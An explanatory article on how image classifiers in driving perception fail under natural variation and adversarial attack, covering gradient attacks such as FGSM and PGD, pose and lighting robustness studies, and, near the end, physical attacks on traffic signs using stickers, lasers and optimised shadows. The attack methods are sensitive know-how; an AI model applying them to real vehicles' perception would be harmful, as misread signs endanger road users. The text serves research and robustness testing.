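# Natural image variation and adversarial attacks on image classifiers in driving perception

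## Camera images, nuisance variation and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Cars use classifiers to read traffic signs and to tell a lorry from a bus. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by training on labelled examples.

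A stop sign can look very different in camera images taken at dusk, in rain, under the shadow of a tree or from the far lane, and a classifier's answer sometimes changes too. Changes like these, which alter the image but not the correct label, are usually called nuisance variation. An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for an input that the classifier gets wrong. Many attacks search among nuisance changes for a viewpoint, shadow or lighting that causes an error. Others change the pixel values directly, often by amounts that a person would hardly notice.

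### From the sign to the brakes

When a car approaches a stop sign in the late afternoon, sunlight reflects off the sign, passes through the windscreen and the lens, and lands on a sensor that turns it into a grid of numbers. Each point on the sensor usually sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so software fills in the other two colours from neighbouring points. The camera normally adjusts how much light the sensor collects based on the brightness of the whole view. If the sun is low behind the sign, the camera reduces the exposure and the red face comes out nearly black. The final image has about a million pixels, each with three values, typically between 0 and 255.

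The sign fills a small part of that frame. Møgelmose, Trivedi and Moeslund divide sign recognition into a detection stage, which finds signs, and a classification stage, which identifies what each sign means, with tracking as an optional third stage. In the example, a detector puts a box round the sign. Software cuts out the box and rescales it to a fixed size, perhaps 48 by 48 pixels, and the classifier returns "stop". A tracker links that result to those from earlier frames. Planning software then sets a stopping point, and the control module applies the brakes.

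This section covers the classification step, which assigns a label to a picture containing a sign or a vehicle. Many current systems have no separate classifier. Detectors such as the one-pass YOLO and the two-pass Faster R-CNN produce boxes and labels together. Most of what holds for a classifier applies to detectors, but a detector can also fail by returning no box at all. *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes mediated perception, the common design in which software first recognises objects and then plans around them, from two alternatives. End-to-end systems go from images to driving commands, and direct perception maps sensor data to a handful of indicators of the driving situation. In these two designs, a stop sign may never receive its own label.

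Misclassifying a sign in one frame does not necessarily change how the car drives. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models on sale in the United States for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, and found that commercial systems commonly store a detected sign's type and position until the car has passed it. Ordinary tracking keeps a detection for a few seconds at most. To hide a stop sign from a system with this "spatial memorization", an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect the sign, whereas making a false sign appear takes only one success. With ten such moments, treated as independent although real video frames are not, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment would succeed in about 35% of approaches. An attack that makes a false sign appear would succeed in about 89%, even if it worked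 only 20% of the time at each moment.

Memory can also prolong an error. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes an attack called Tracker Hijacking that causes a long-lasting tracking failure by disturbing only a few frames.

### Scores, margin and gradient

Before it returns a label, the network computes one score for each class, so a classifier with 43 classes produces 43 numbers. A function called softmax turns these into positive values that add up to one, and the class with the highest value becomes the answer. Write s(x, i) for the score of class i on image x, and y for the correct class. The margin is the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival:

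m(x) = s(x, y) − max s(x, i), with the maximum over all classes i other than y.

If the correct class, "stop", scores 9.1 and the next best class, "no entry", scores 6.4, the margin is 2.7. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The decision boundary is the set of images for which two classes tie for the highest score, and an attacker has to move an image across it to cause an error.

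The gradient shows how to change the image. It has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the margin changes as that value rises. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the weights, which stay fixed during an attack. For a small change δ to the image, the new margin is roughly the old margin plus the sum of each gradient entry multiplied by the matching entry of δ.

Without a limit on δ, the task would be trivial, since the attacker could swap in a picture of a different sign. The usual limit is on a norm, a measure of the size of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A 48 by 48 colour crop has 6,912 values. Shifting every value by 2 grey levels gives an L-infinity norm of 2 and an L2 norm of about 166. Shifting only one value by 166 gives about the same L2 norm,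 but an L-infinity norm of 166. An L-infinity limit of 2 therefore allows a faint change over the whole picture but not a single bright dot.

The fast gradient sign method takes the most damaging step on the linear estimate under an L-infinity limit ε. It moves every value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) writes this as x′ = x + ε·sign(∇g(x)), where g is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, such as the classifier's error. On this estimate, the margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

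An example with invented numbers illustrates why this works. If every gradient entry has size 0.001, changing one pixel value hardly affects the margin, but shifting all 6,912 values by 2 levels in the right direction lowers it by 13.8, about five times the 2.7 available. Random noise of the same strength typically moves the margin by less than 0.2 because it mostly cancels out. Real networks are not linear, so the estimate becomes less accurate as the image moves away from its starting point. Projected gradient descent, which Yan and Yin call the de facto effective gradient attack, therefore takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each one and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted region.

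An attacker may accept any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or want a particular one, such as a speed limit instead of "stop" (a targeted attack). A targeted attack optimises a different quantity. In the Carlini–Wagner attack, which Yan and Yin also describe, the attacker looks for a small δ that raises the target class's score above every other class's score, and can require a chosen margin.

### What the attacker knows

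All of this assumes a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can therefore compute the gradient. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge but has three alternatives. If the system returns its confidence in each class, a score-based attack can estimate useful directions by trial. If it returns only the label, a decision-based attack must search along the decision boundary, which takes many more queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker sends no queries and instead builds the adversarial example on a different network, the surrogate, in the hope that it also works on the real one.

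Attacks on cars on the road realistically have to transfer from other models, because manufacturers do not publish their own. Such transfer is much less reliable than the academic results suggest. Wang and colleagues tested published sticker and poster attacks, which had already transferred between academic models, in 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate and car. The attacks had no effect in 28 of them, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But an attack that did work on a function of a particular car could work every time, so an average over car models is a poor guide to the risk for any one of them.

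### The sign datasets

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), one of two photograph collections often used in work on sign classifiers, has 51,840 images in 43 classes, including stop signs. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues cut the images from about ten hours of daytime video, filmed from a car in March, October and November 2010, as they describe in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). Each physical sign yields a track, the sequence of images from when the sign appears in the distance until the car passes it. The team kept 30 evenly spaced images from each track, because a slow approach to a stop sign would otherwise add many near-duplicates. They also put all images of each physical sign in either the training set or the test set, so that a network cannot score well by memorising individual signs.

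Within each GTSRB track, the sign stays the same while resolution, blur, lighting and perspective vary, so the dataset contains a lot of nuisance variation. However, it has no night driving, and its annotations record each sign's position and size but not the lighting or viewing angle.

UCSD's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* covers American signs, with 47 sign types and 7,855 annotations on 6,610 video frames. Some frames are in colour and some in grey, the smallest signs measure 6 by 6 pixels, and each annotation records whether the sign is partly hidden. Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2015), in *Detection of US Traffic Signs*, almost doubled the collection and added video for testing tracking. They warn that a system that works well in Europe may not work in the United States because the signs look so different.

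Synthetic images fill a gap in both collections. For *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) rendered 105,500 images of 211 German sign classes and recorded the environment and camera settings for each one. Researchers can therefore sort errors by lighting. How far the results apply to real roads depends on how realistic the rendering is, which the team checked using GTSRB.

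As early as the 2011 GTSRB competition, a committee of convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of an image, labelled 99.46% of the 12,630 test images correctly. A single physical sign accounted for more than 15% of the roughly 68 errors. It was a diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, and the committee failed on the half of its images that were so over-exposed that the yellow centre had mostly vanished. All of the sign's images came from the same drive, and no attacker was involved.

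### Two definitions of nuisance

Over-exposure looks like an obvious nuisance, but the word has two technical meanings, and they sometimes disagree.

One definition of a nuisance is statistical. In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) call a random quantity n a nuisance if it affects the image x but carries no information about the label y. This condition is written I(y;n) = 0, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For example, if stop signs are in shadow exactly as often as every other kind of sign, shadow doesn't help predict the label, so it is a nuisance.

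Achille and Soatto also prove what they call the task-nuisance decomposition. For any joint distribution of images x and discrete labels y, there is a variable n, independent of y, such that x = f(y, n), where f is a deterministic function. Here n accounts for everything about the image that the label does not determine.

The proof is easiest to follow if each image is reduced to one number, its brightness. Let n be a random number between 0 and 1, and let f("stop", n) return the brightness at rank n among stop-sign images, so that n = 0.5 gives the median and n = 0.9 gives a value that 90% of stop-sign images fall below. The function is defined the same way for every other class. Applying f to a label and a rank drawn separately at random reproduces the joint distribution of brightness and label. The rank is independent of the label by construction, even if stop signs are generally darker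 than other signs. For real images, the proof first maps each picture to a single real number, which is mathematically valid but has no practical use.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable n exists, but n need not correspond to sun angle, distance or any other quantity an engineer could measure. The theorem also requires discrete labels, such as sign classes, so it does not cover steering angles.

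The other definition, from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018), uses an oracle o, an ideal labeller whose answer counts as correct. A change Δx to an image x is a nuisance if o(x + Δx) = o(x), and semantic if the oracle's label changes. This definition doesn't involve probabilities and applies to one image and one change at a time, so the same kind of change can be a nuisance for one sign and semantic for another. For example, a stop sign turned upside down is still a stop sign, but a blue "ahead only" sign rotated a quarter turn clockwise means "turn right".

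In practice the oracle is a panel of people, who make mistakes. Stallkamp and colleagues showed the GTSRB test images to 32 volunteers, who got 98.84% of them right on average. The best individual, who worked through the whole test set, reached 99.22%. The official labels come from annotators who looked at the full camera frames, which contain more information than a small dark crop. This difference matters for harsh changes of light, because a panel that sees only a sufficiently darkened crop can no longer tell that the object in the street is still a stop sign.

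Snow can be a nuisance under one definition but not the other. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 sign photographs, of which 100 show an ice warning and 900 show something else. Authorities put ice warnings where winters are hard, so snow appears in 60 of the 100 and in only 45 of the 900. A photograph picked at random has a 10% chance of showing an ice warning, but one with snow in it has a 57% chance (60 out of 105). The mutual information between snow and label is about 0.13 bits, out of the label's 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so snow is not a nuisance in this dataset under the statistical definition. It is a nuisance under the oracle's definition, because any oracle still answers "stop" when a stop sign is dusted with snow.

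A network trained on those photographs would gain accuracy by treating snow as evidence for an ice warning. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, with the examples of cows on grass and penguins near snow. They use "nuisance" for a variable whose correlation with the label may not last, whereas Achille and Soatto's definition excludes such variables. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) likewise uses the word only for features whose relationship with the label changes across settings such as time and place.

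Puli and colleagues reconcile the two meanings with the nuisance-randomized distribution, an altered version of the data in which nuisance and label are independent. One way to construct it is to weight each photograph by the overall frequency of its label divided by the frequency of that label among images with the same nuisance. In the example, each snowy image of an ice warning gets a weight of 0.175, and each snowy image of any other sign gets 2.1. Ice warnings then make up 10% of the snowy images, as they do of the whole set, so snow no longer predicts the label.

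An attack needs a change to the image that changes the classifier's output but not the true label, so the definition of the oracle determines which changes are allowed. The correlation is useful to the attacker only as a guide to which changes to try first. In this dataset, adding snow to a stop sign would be a good start.

### Nuisances as transformations

Some nuisances form a mathematical group, meaning that any two of the changes combine into another of the same kind, and each has an inverse that undoes it. For example, rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 20 is the same as rotating it by 30, and rotating it 30 degrees the other way restores the original. Translations, which shift an image sideways or up and down, also form a group. Achille and Soatto call a function f of an image x invariant to a group if f(g·x) = f(x) for every transformation g in the group. An invariant representation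 is an internal description of the image that meets this condition, and careful network design can provide part of this invariance for simple groups.

Occlusion has no inverse, because no operation on the picture can recover the letters "ST" once a branch covers them. The effects of shadow and glare can be reversed only in some cases. Software could correct a mild shadow by scaling the brightness back up, but at the ends of the sensor's range differences in brightness are lost for good, as they were in the yellow centre of that German sign. A shadow's outline also depends on the sun and the object blocking it, both of which may be outside the frame. Achille and Soatto conclude that networks must learn from data to be insensitive to complex nuisances like these.

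Only some changes of viewpoint can be described by a group of image transformations. A sign is flat, so viewing it from the side distorts its image by a projective map, which can turn a square into a slanted quadrilateral. Projective maps form a group. A parked van is not flat, and walking around it reveals surfaces that the earlier picture did not contain, so transforming that picture cannot produce the new view. Even image rotations form a group only approximately on a pixel grid, because resampling blurs the image and the corners fall outside the frame.

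Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, give a more general description that covers all these cases. They define a model of natural variation as a function G(x, d) that takes an image x and a nuisance parameter d and returns the altered image. The parameter sets the size of the change, which need not be invertible. For rotation, d is an angle between 0 and 360 degrees. For recolouring the background behind a handwritten digit, d is three numbers, for red, green and blue. Snowfall has no formula, so for weather they train a generative network on unlabelled images and use it as G, with d ranging from a dusting to a blizzard. A learned G can go too far. If the snow it adds hides both the word STOP and the outline of the octagon, the change is no longer a nuisance, but establishing that requires an oracle.

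The function f(y, n) builds an image from only a label and a value of n. G(x, d) changes one aspect of an existing photograph, which makes it much easier to use. As d varies, the altered images trace out a curve or a low-dimensional sheet in the space of all images. These images can be far from the original. For example, a 30-degree rotation changes thousands of pixel values, many of them by a lot, so it is a large change in either norm even though it is trivial to a driver.

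Pixel changes fit the same formula. Robey and colleagues point out that G(x, d) = x + d, with a limit on the norm of d, is the classic adversarial setting. Here d has one entry for each value in the image, which makes 6,912 for the small crop above, compared with one for rotation.

### Adversarial examples and what the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen so that the classifier's answer differs from the oracle's. Jacobsen and colleagues add that, in the common case, the attacker starts with an image x and the classifier's answer changes between x and the new image. They separately treat the reverse failure, excessive invariance, in which the true label changes but the classifier's answer does not. The washed-out right-of-way signs in GTSRB caused errors but were not adversarial examples, because nobody chose them to cause errors. The same images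 would qualify if someone had found them by searching through exposure settings until the committee failed.

Attacks differ mainly in what they permit the attacker to touch.

| Attack | What the attacker may change | What limits the change | On a stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbation | Any value in the digital image | A norm, such as L-infinity | Every value moves by at most 2 grey levels |
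| Natural-variation attack | Only nuisance parameters, such as pose, shadow or brightness | The range of d over which the label holds | The worst angle or shadow position within that range |
| Printed patch | A bounded area of the sign, with any pattern | The area, and what a printer and a camera can reproduce | Stickers above and below the word |

To perturb pixels directly, an attacker needs access to the data between the camera and the classifier. Such access is hard to get in a moving car, but plausible. *Safety in Embodied AI* includes an attack called HitM that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. Physical attacks don't need this access because they change the scene or the light that reaches the lens. They usually use stickers or posters, but the survey also lists ELA, which predicts the pose of a traffic sign and steers a laser pattern onto it in real time.

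Natural-variation attacks can be digital or physical. A researcher may search over the parameters d in software, using G to generate the images, or someone may tilt a sign or use a board to cast a shadow on it. The search is easy when there are few parameters. If the only parameter is an angle, an attacker can try every degree without needing a gradient, so the attack works with only black-box access to the classifier.

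A printed patch is an artificial change that can turn a pixel inside its area from black to white, so it doesn't meet an L-infinity limit of 2, and passers-by can easily see it. It still counts as adversarial because they still read the sign as "stop". The patch must also work despite nuisance variation, since the camera captures it from many distances and in different lighting. Attackers therefore often use expectation over transformation, which optimises the pattern for its average effect over many sampled viewpoints and lighting conditions.

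Altered signs and bad light can also occur together on a real road. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) includes a scenario with an adversarially altered stop sign and severe sun glare. As the car approached the sign, the perception system never became reliable within the necessary safety distance. Small changes in the sun's height greatly changed the outcome.

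## Average and worst-case errors under changed viewpoint and light

A classifier may read a stop sign correctly at most tilt angles and misread it in a few narrow ranges. These ranges form an error region, the set of nuisance parameters d for which the classifier's answer is wrong. An engineer estimating how often cars will misread the sign needs to know the size of this region, but an attacker who can set the tilt can cause an error however small the region is.

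Write c(x) for the classifier's answer to image x. As before, y is the correct label and G(x, d) is the altered image. The average error measures reliability:

A(x) = probability that c(G(x, d)) ≠ y, with d drawn at random from a distribution p.

The worst-case error measures security against someone who can choose any d in a permitted range D:

W(x) = 1 if c(G(x, d)) ≠ y for at least one d in D, and 0 otherwise.

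Averaging either quantity over a test set gives an error rate, and subtracting that from one gives the accuracy. A(x) depends on how often each pose or lighting condition occurs, so it changes with p even if the classifier stays the same. W(x) depends on the limits of D but not on these frequencies.

Suppose a classifier misreads a sign at 3 of 100 equally likely poses. Its average error is 3%, but its worst-case error is 100% because an attacker who can choose the pose always succeeds. Trying all 100 poses will find one that the classifier misreads, and 10 random tries will find one about 26% of the time.

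Two classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy can have very different worst-case errors, meaning the share of signs they misclassify in at least one pose. In a test set of 100 signs, each shown in 100 poses, a classifier that misclassifies every sign in 3 poses has an average error of 3% and a worst-case error of 100%. If it instead misclassifies the same 3 signs in every pose and never misclassifies the other 97, both errors are 3%.

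### Estimating the average

Random sampling estimates the average error with little computation. Fawzi and Frossard give a general method in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*. They choose a distribution over nuisance parameters, draw N values for each of M images, transform the images and average the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. The result, between 0 and 1, measures confidence in the correct class rather than accuracy. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 and every other class less, its prediction is correct but counts as only 0.4 in the average.

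According to their theorem, M ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2t²) images are enough to estimate the true score to within t with probability 1 − δ. For a tolerance of 0.02 and 95% confidence, that is about 4,600 images. The formula doesn't depend on the number of nuisance parameters, so sampling is practical even for complicated changes. By contrast, an exhaustive search with 31 values per parameter takes 31 trials for one parameter and about 888 million for six.

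Fawzi and Frossard also state that if every image has the same nuisance distribution, the product NM can replace M in the formula. This can't hold in general, because a million versions of one photograph provide no information about another photograph. Replacing M matters for their comparison of four networks for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, because the comparison used only 200 images. The networks scored between 0.62 and 0.68 under smooth local distortions, but the formula with M = 200 guarantees each score only to within about 0.10.

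Their tests on handwritten digits show that ordinary test accuracy can improve with little gain in robustness. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, cut a small network's test error from 1.26% to 0.88% but raised its robustness score under moderate distortions only from 0.76 to 0.77. Training with some randomly shifted digits raised that score to 0.85, although the test error fell only to 1.04%.

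The same method finds failures with a random walk through the nuisance parameters. At each step, it proposes a nearby value and tends to accept it if the classifier is less confident there and the value is reasonably likely to occur. The walk collects plausible failures instead of the single worst one. Even the most robust digit network, which scored 0.96 under mild distortions, mistook slightly transformed 2s for 7s, 8s and 3s.

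### Rotations and shifts of a flat image

Researchers can measure both average and worst-case error on the same images when an image transformation has only two or three parameters. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size in each direction. They tested networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet.

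For each image, the grid search tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every combination. The team also tried a "worst-of-10" attack, which picks the most harmful of ten random changes, and a gradient attack with 200 steps.

| Accuracy (%) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
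| One random change | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Worst of 10 random changes | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Gradient attack | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Grid search | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the network classifies about 61% of images correctly after a random rotation and shift, but fewer than 3% when a grid search picks the worst combination for each image. If every image failed at the same share of combinations, accuracy on the worst of ten random tries would be below 1%. It was actually 20%, so some images fail at many angles and shifts and others at very few. Engstrom and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the grid points at which each image was misclassified. Most images failed at only a small number, but a significant fraction failed at 20% or more of the grid points.

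The gradient attack works well on pixel values, but with rotations and shifts it did no better than a single random change on CIFAR-10 and hardly better on ImageNet. As the angle and shift vary, the network's error rises and falls over many small peaks, and following the gradient leads only to the nearest one. The harmful angles for an ImageNet photograph often lie in several separate bands. A developer who tests rotations only with a gradient attack would greatly overestimate the network's safety.

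Rotating an image pushes its corners out of the frame, which might have removed information the network needed. To check this, the team placed each image on a larger black canvas so nothing was lost, and trained networks on these padded images. Grid search still cut accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

On ImageNet, training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised average accuracy much more than worst-case accuracy. Accuracy under a random change rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, but accuracy under the worst change found by grid search rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by ten points. Training on the worst of ten random changes, an early method related to viewpoint-invariant training, raised worst-case accuracy to 52.8%.

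### Poses in three dimensions

Rotating a photo of the front of a bus doesn't reveal its side, so Alcorn, Li and colleagues used 3D models in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They modeled 30 objects relevant to traffic, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. They placed each object at random positions in front of a virtual camera and rotated it randomly around all three axes. The classifier was Inception-v3, a Google network trained on ImageNet.

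For the median object, the network labelled only 3.09% of the random poses correctly, so it failed on about 97% of the pose space. This is an average error, although people often quote it as though it described an attack. The poses came from a distribution that doesn't occur on roads, with buses upside down, far away or so close that they overflow the frame. When Alcorn and colleagues showed the network the same objects upright, from 36 ordinary viewpoints each, its error was 17%, and the difference is entirely due to the choice of distribution p.

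Their test of small changes is more relevant to driving. They started from poses that the network classified correctly and altered one parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 10 degrees of yaw (turning left or right), 8 degrees of pitch (tipping forwards or back) or 9 degrees of roll. A sideways shift equivalent to 2 pixels was also typically enough. A finer search might have found smaller changes. However, the starting poses came from the same random sampling, so many were already unusual.

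Poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled other networks. For each object, the team took 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different dataset, misclassified 75.5% of the poses for the 13 object types it could recognise.

AlexNet's high error rate on poses that fooled Inception-v3 is weak evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same 30 objects in a separate test. Stronger evidence is that the networks often made the same mistake. With 1,000 possible labels, ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of the cases it got wrong, and AlexNet did so in 10.1% of its own errors.

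*ViewFool* (Dong et al., 2022) extended the search to models built from real objects. The method represents each object as a neural radiance field, a network trained on photographs of the object that can render it from new camera positions. It then searches for a distribution of harmful viewpoints, with a term in the objective that rewards diversity. A region of harmful viewpoints is more useful to an attacker than a single point because nobody can place a camera exactly. The examples include a traffic light and a street sign.

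The object set has 100 objects in 85 classes, and the search produced a test set called ImageNet-V. Its successor, ImageNet-V+, is ten times larger, with nearly 100,000 images, according to *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023). A fixed test set makes it easy to compare networks, but a new network's accuracy on it is neither its average nor its worst-case accuracy. The images overrepresent views that were hard for the networks used in the search, and the new network may fail on other views that only a new search would find.

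### Small changes inside the training distribution

Alcorn and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first, which would explain most of these results, is that the networks were trained on few such views. People photograph buses upright and from the front or side, so ImageNet contains few buses from below. The second is that networks are fragile even close to poses that are common in their training data.

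Madan, Sasaki and colleagues built a training set with no rare views for *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (2025), an earlier version of which appeared as *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021). They rendered 40 3D models from each of 11 categories, 1,000 times per model, for a total of roughly half a million images. Every image had its own random camera and one to four random lights. All objects had the same plain material and background, so neither texture nor scenery could reveal the category.

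Ten numbers describe the camera, including its position, the point it faces, its rotation and its field of view. Another eleven describe each light. The team sampled these numbers in the same way for every category, so neither viewpoint nor lighting was correlated with the label. They drew the training and test images from the same distribution.

They then searched for errors near correctly classified test images, using a method they call CMA-Search. It renders the scene with a batch of slightly different camera or light settings, then moves towards those that make the network do worse. It uses no gradient and stays within the range of settings used in training.

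For 71% of the images, the search found a camera change that caused an error in ResNet18, a standard convolutional network. The average change in camera position was only 1.83% of the available range. Changing the lights caused errors for 42% of the images, with an average change of 6.52%. The table also includes two networks designed to tolerate sideways shifts of an image, and two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate.

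| Network | Accuracy on random views (%) | Correct images broken by camera search (%) | Correct images broken by light search (%) | Accuracy left after camera search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75 | 71 | 42 | 22 |
| Anti-Aliased Network | 82 | 45 | 40 | 45 |
| Truly Shift Invariant Network | 80 | 53 | 25 | 38 |
| ViT | 58 | 85 | 65 | 9 |
| DeiT | 63 | 85 | 51 | 9 |

The last column multiplies accuracy on random views by the share of correctly classified images for which the search found no error, which puts average and worst-case accuracy on the same scale. ResNet18's accuracy falls from 75% on random views to about 22% under the search, and a more thorough search could only lower that figure. Tolerance to two-dimensional image shifts helps somewhat, but it does not make a network tolerant to three-dimensional camera movement.

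A bias towards popular viewpoints, one version of the missing-data explanation, can't have caused these failures, because the training set had no popular viewpoints. When Madan and colleagues plotted the errors against camera position and rotation, they also found no clear region where the networks failed. People, by contrast, have particular trouble with objects that are upside down or seen from unusual angles.

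But the networks may still have had too little data, because a uniform sample of the camera parameters, though unbiased, is still very sparse. Splitting the range of each of the ten parameters into two halves gives 1,024 cells, so 1,000 images per object leave about one image in each cell, before counting the lights.

A simpler experiment in the same study supports this reading. The team trained networks to separate two groups of random points, one with every coordinate between −10 and 10 and the other with every coordinate between 20 and 40. The task is very easy, and the networks classified over 99% of new points correctly. Yet until the training set became very large, the search could start from nearly every correctly classified point and find a misclassified point in the same group.

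Above a critical amount of data, some networks became robust. Going from 20 coordinates to 100 raised the amount required almost a hundredfold, and with 500 coordinates even 10 million points were not enough. In the 100-coordinate case, adding 20,000 of the discovered errors to 100,000 training points brought no improvement. Robustness also depended on the random starting weights. When the team retrained a robust 20-coordinate network from different starting weights, the search for errors succeeded 99% of the time.

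Madan and colleagues attribute the errors to the boundaries between the true classes. In a space with many dimensions, most points are close to such a boundary, and a finite training set contains too few examples there to fix its exact position. They plotted errors clustering near the boundary for the random points. They could not do the same for the rendered objects, because the boundary between two categories is hard to define, so the evidence for their explanation is indirect for images.

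It is also uncertain how far the attack rates apply to sign classifiers. The attacked networks got between 18% and 42% of random views wrong before any search began, whereas good sign classifiers get less than 1% of their test images wrong. A network that is wrong so often probably has an error close to almost any view it classifies correctly. The correct labels came from the 3D models, and some views from a randomly placed camera will be hard for people too.

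### Foundation models

The classifiers in these experiments are small by current standards. Foundation models are much larger networks, trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Many are vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. CLIP, one of the best known, learned from 400 million such pairs and can classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class.

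Training on this scale did not remove CLIP's worst-case failures. Madan and colleagues used a view-synthesis network to simulate small camera movements around ImageNet photographs, and found movements that changed CLIP's answer from correct to wrong. They excluded blurry synthesised views. The examples do not give a failure rate, and the synthetic views may not belong to the distribution of ordinary photographs.

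In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied nine foundation models using household products and everyday objects filmed from all sides. They called a view unstable if moving the camera slightly caused an unusually large change in the model's internal description of the image. They divided unstable views into accidental views, which hide the object's shape, as when a painting is seen exactly edge-on, and other views, which are mostly uncommon in training data.

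On the filmed objects, CLIP correctly classified 78.6% of stable views, 68.5% of uncommon ones and 48.4% of accidental ones. The ten-point drop for uncommon views is more relevant to invariance, because an accidental view may hide what identifies the object, in which case the change is not a nuisance. The other models, each tested with a simple added classifier, also lost accuracy on unstable views.

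Different models were mostly unstable on different uncommon views. The average overlap between two models' sets of these views was 0.12, where 1 means the sets are identical. This suggests that an attacker who finds a bad viewpoint for one foundation model can't assume it will work on another. But the result isn't directly comparable with the transfer rates for ImageNet classifiers, because an unstable description does not always produce a wrong label.

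Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 vision-language models in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*. One of their tests used ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 unmodified photographs selected because several versions of ResNet-50 misclassified them. People recognise about 90% of these. The researchers also tested the models on animal pictures generated from scene descriptions with words such as "foggy" and "stretching". A genetic algorithm had searched for descriptions that cause errors.

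CLIP models scored 38.25% on the generated pictures, even though there were only ten animals to choose from. SigLIP2, a newer family, did best in nearly all the classification tests. Jia and colleagues tentatively attribute this to more varied or better targeted training data. Versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist pixel perturbations scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, worse than ordinary CLIP.

Newer models can do considerably better on hard natural images, but neither study establishes whether scale has narrowed the gap between average and worst-case errors. Both mainly report averages over sets of difficult images. The genetic algorithm searched for errors over scene descriptions, not over camera angle or light. Measuring how the gap changes with scale would require testing models of increasing size from one family, each with both random sampling and a search for errors over the same range of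 poses and lighting.

### Loss of visibility on the road

Outside the laboratory, the conditions that matter most are often those that degrade the image. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's investigation EA26002 concerns Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust, and covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes. It is an engineering analysis (EA), a stage that comes before any decision to seek a recall.

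The investigation is about loss of visibility that the system fails to detect. There was no attacker, and the agency has made no finding about whether a classifier's output stays the same when the light changes. Thick fog or direct glare can remove the object from the image, leaving even a perfectly invariant classifier nothing to recognise. The safe response is for the system to detect that the camera's view is obscured and warn the driver or slow down.

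The nine crashes do not give an average error rate either. That would require knowing how far these cars drove in glare, fog and dust with the system switched on, and how often the system failed without causing a crash.

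## Attacks that use shadow, sunlight and other light on traffic signs

The glare and fog in those crashes occurred by chance, but an attacker can choose where shade or light falls on a sign. Light attacks include shadows, coloured projections and infrared light that cameras record but people can't see. A successful attack is evidence of errors in everyday driving only if similar light could fall on a sign without an attacker.

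### Describing shade and light with a few numbers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, represent a shadow as a dark triangle and leave everything outside the sign unchanged. They convert the image to a format that separates lightness from colour, then multiply the lightness inside the triangle by a number, k. Changing only the lightness is a fair approximation, because in 400 photographs of real shadows, shaded areas had on average 43% of the lightness of lit areas, while the two colour channels kept 99% and 90% of their values. The scene determines k, so the search covers only the six coordinates of the triangle's corners.

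The attack uses particle swarm optimisation, which starts with a set of random triangles and measures the classifier's confidence in the correct class under each one. Each triangle then moves towards its own best position so far and the best position of any triangle. The search stops as soon as the label changes. It is a score-based black-box attack because it uses only the classifier's output scores.

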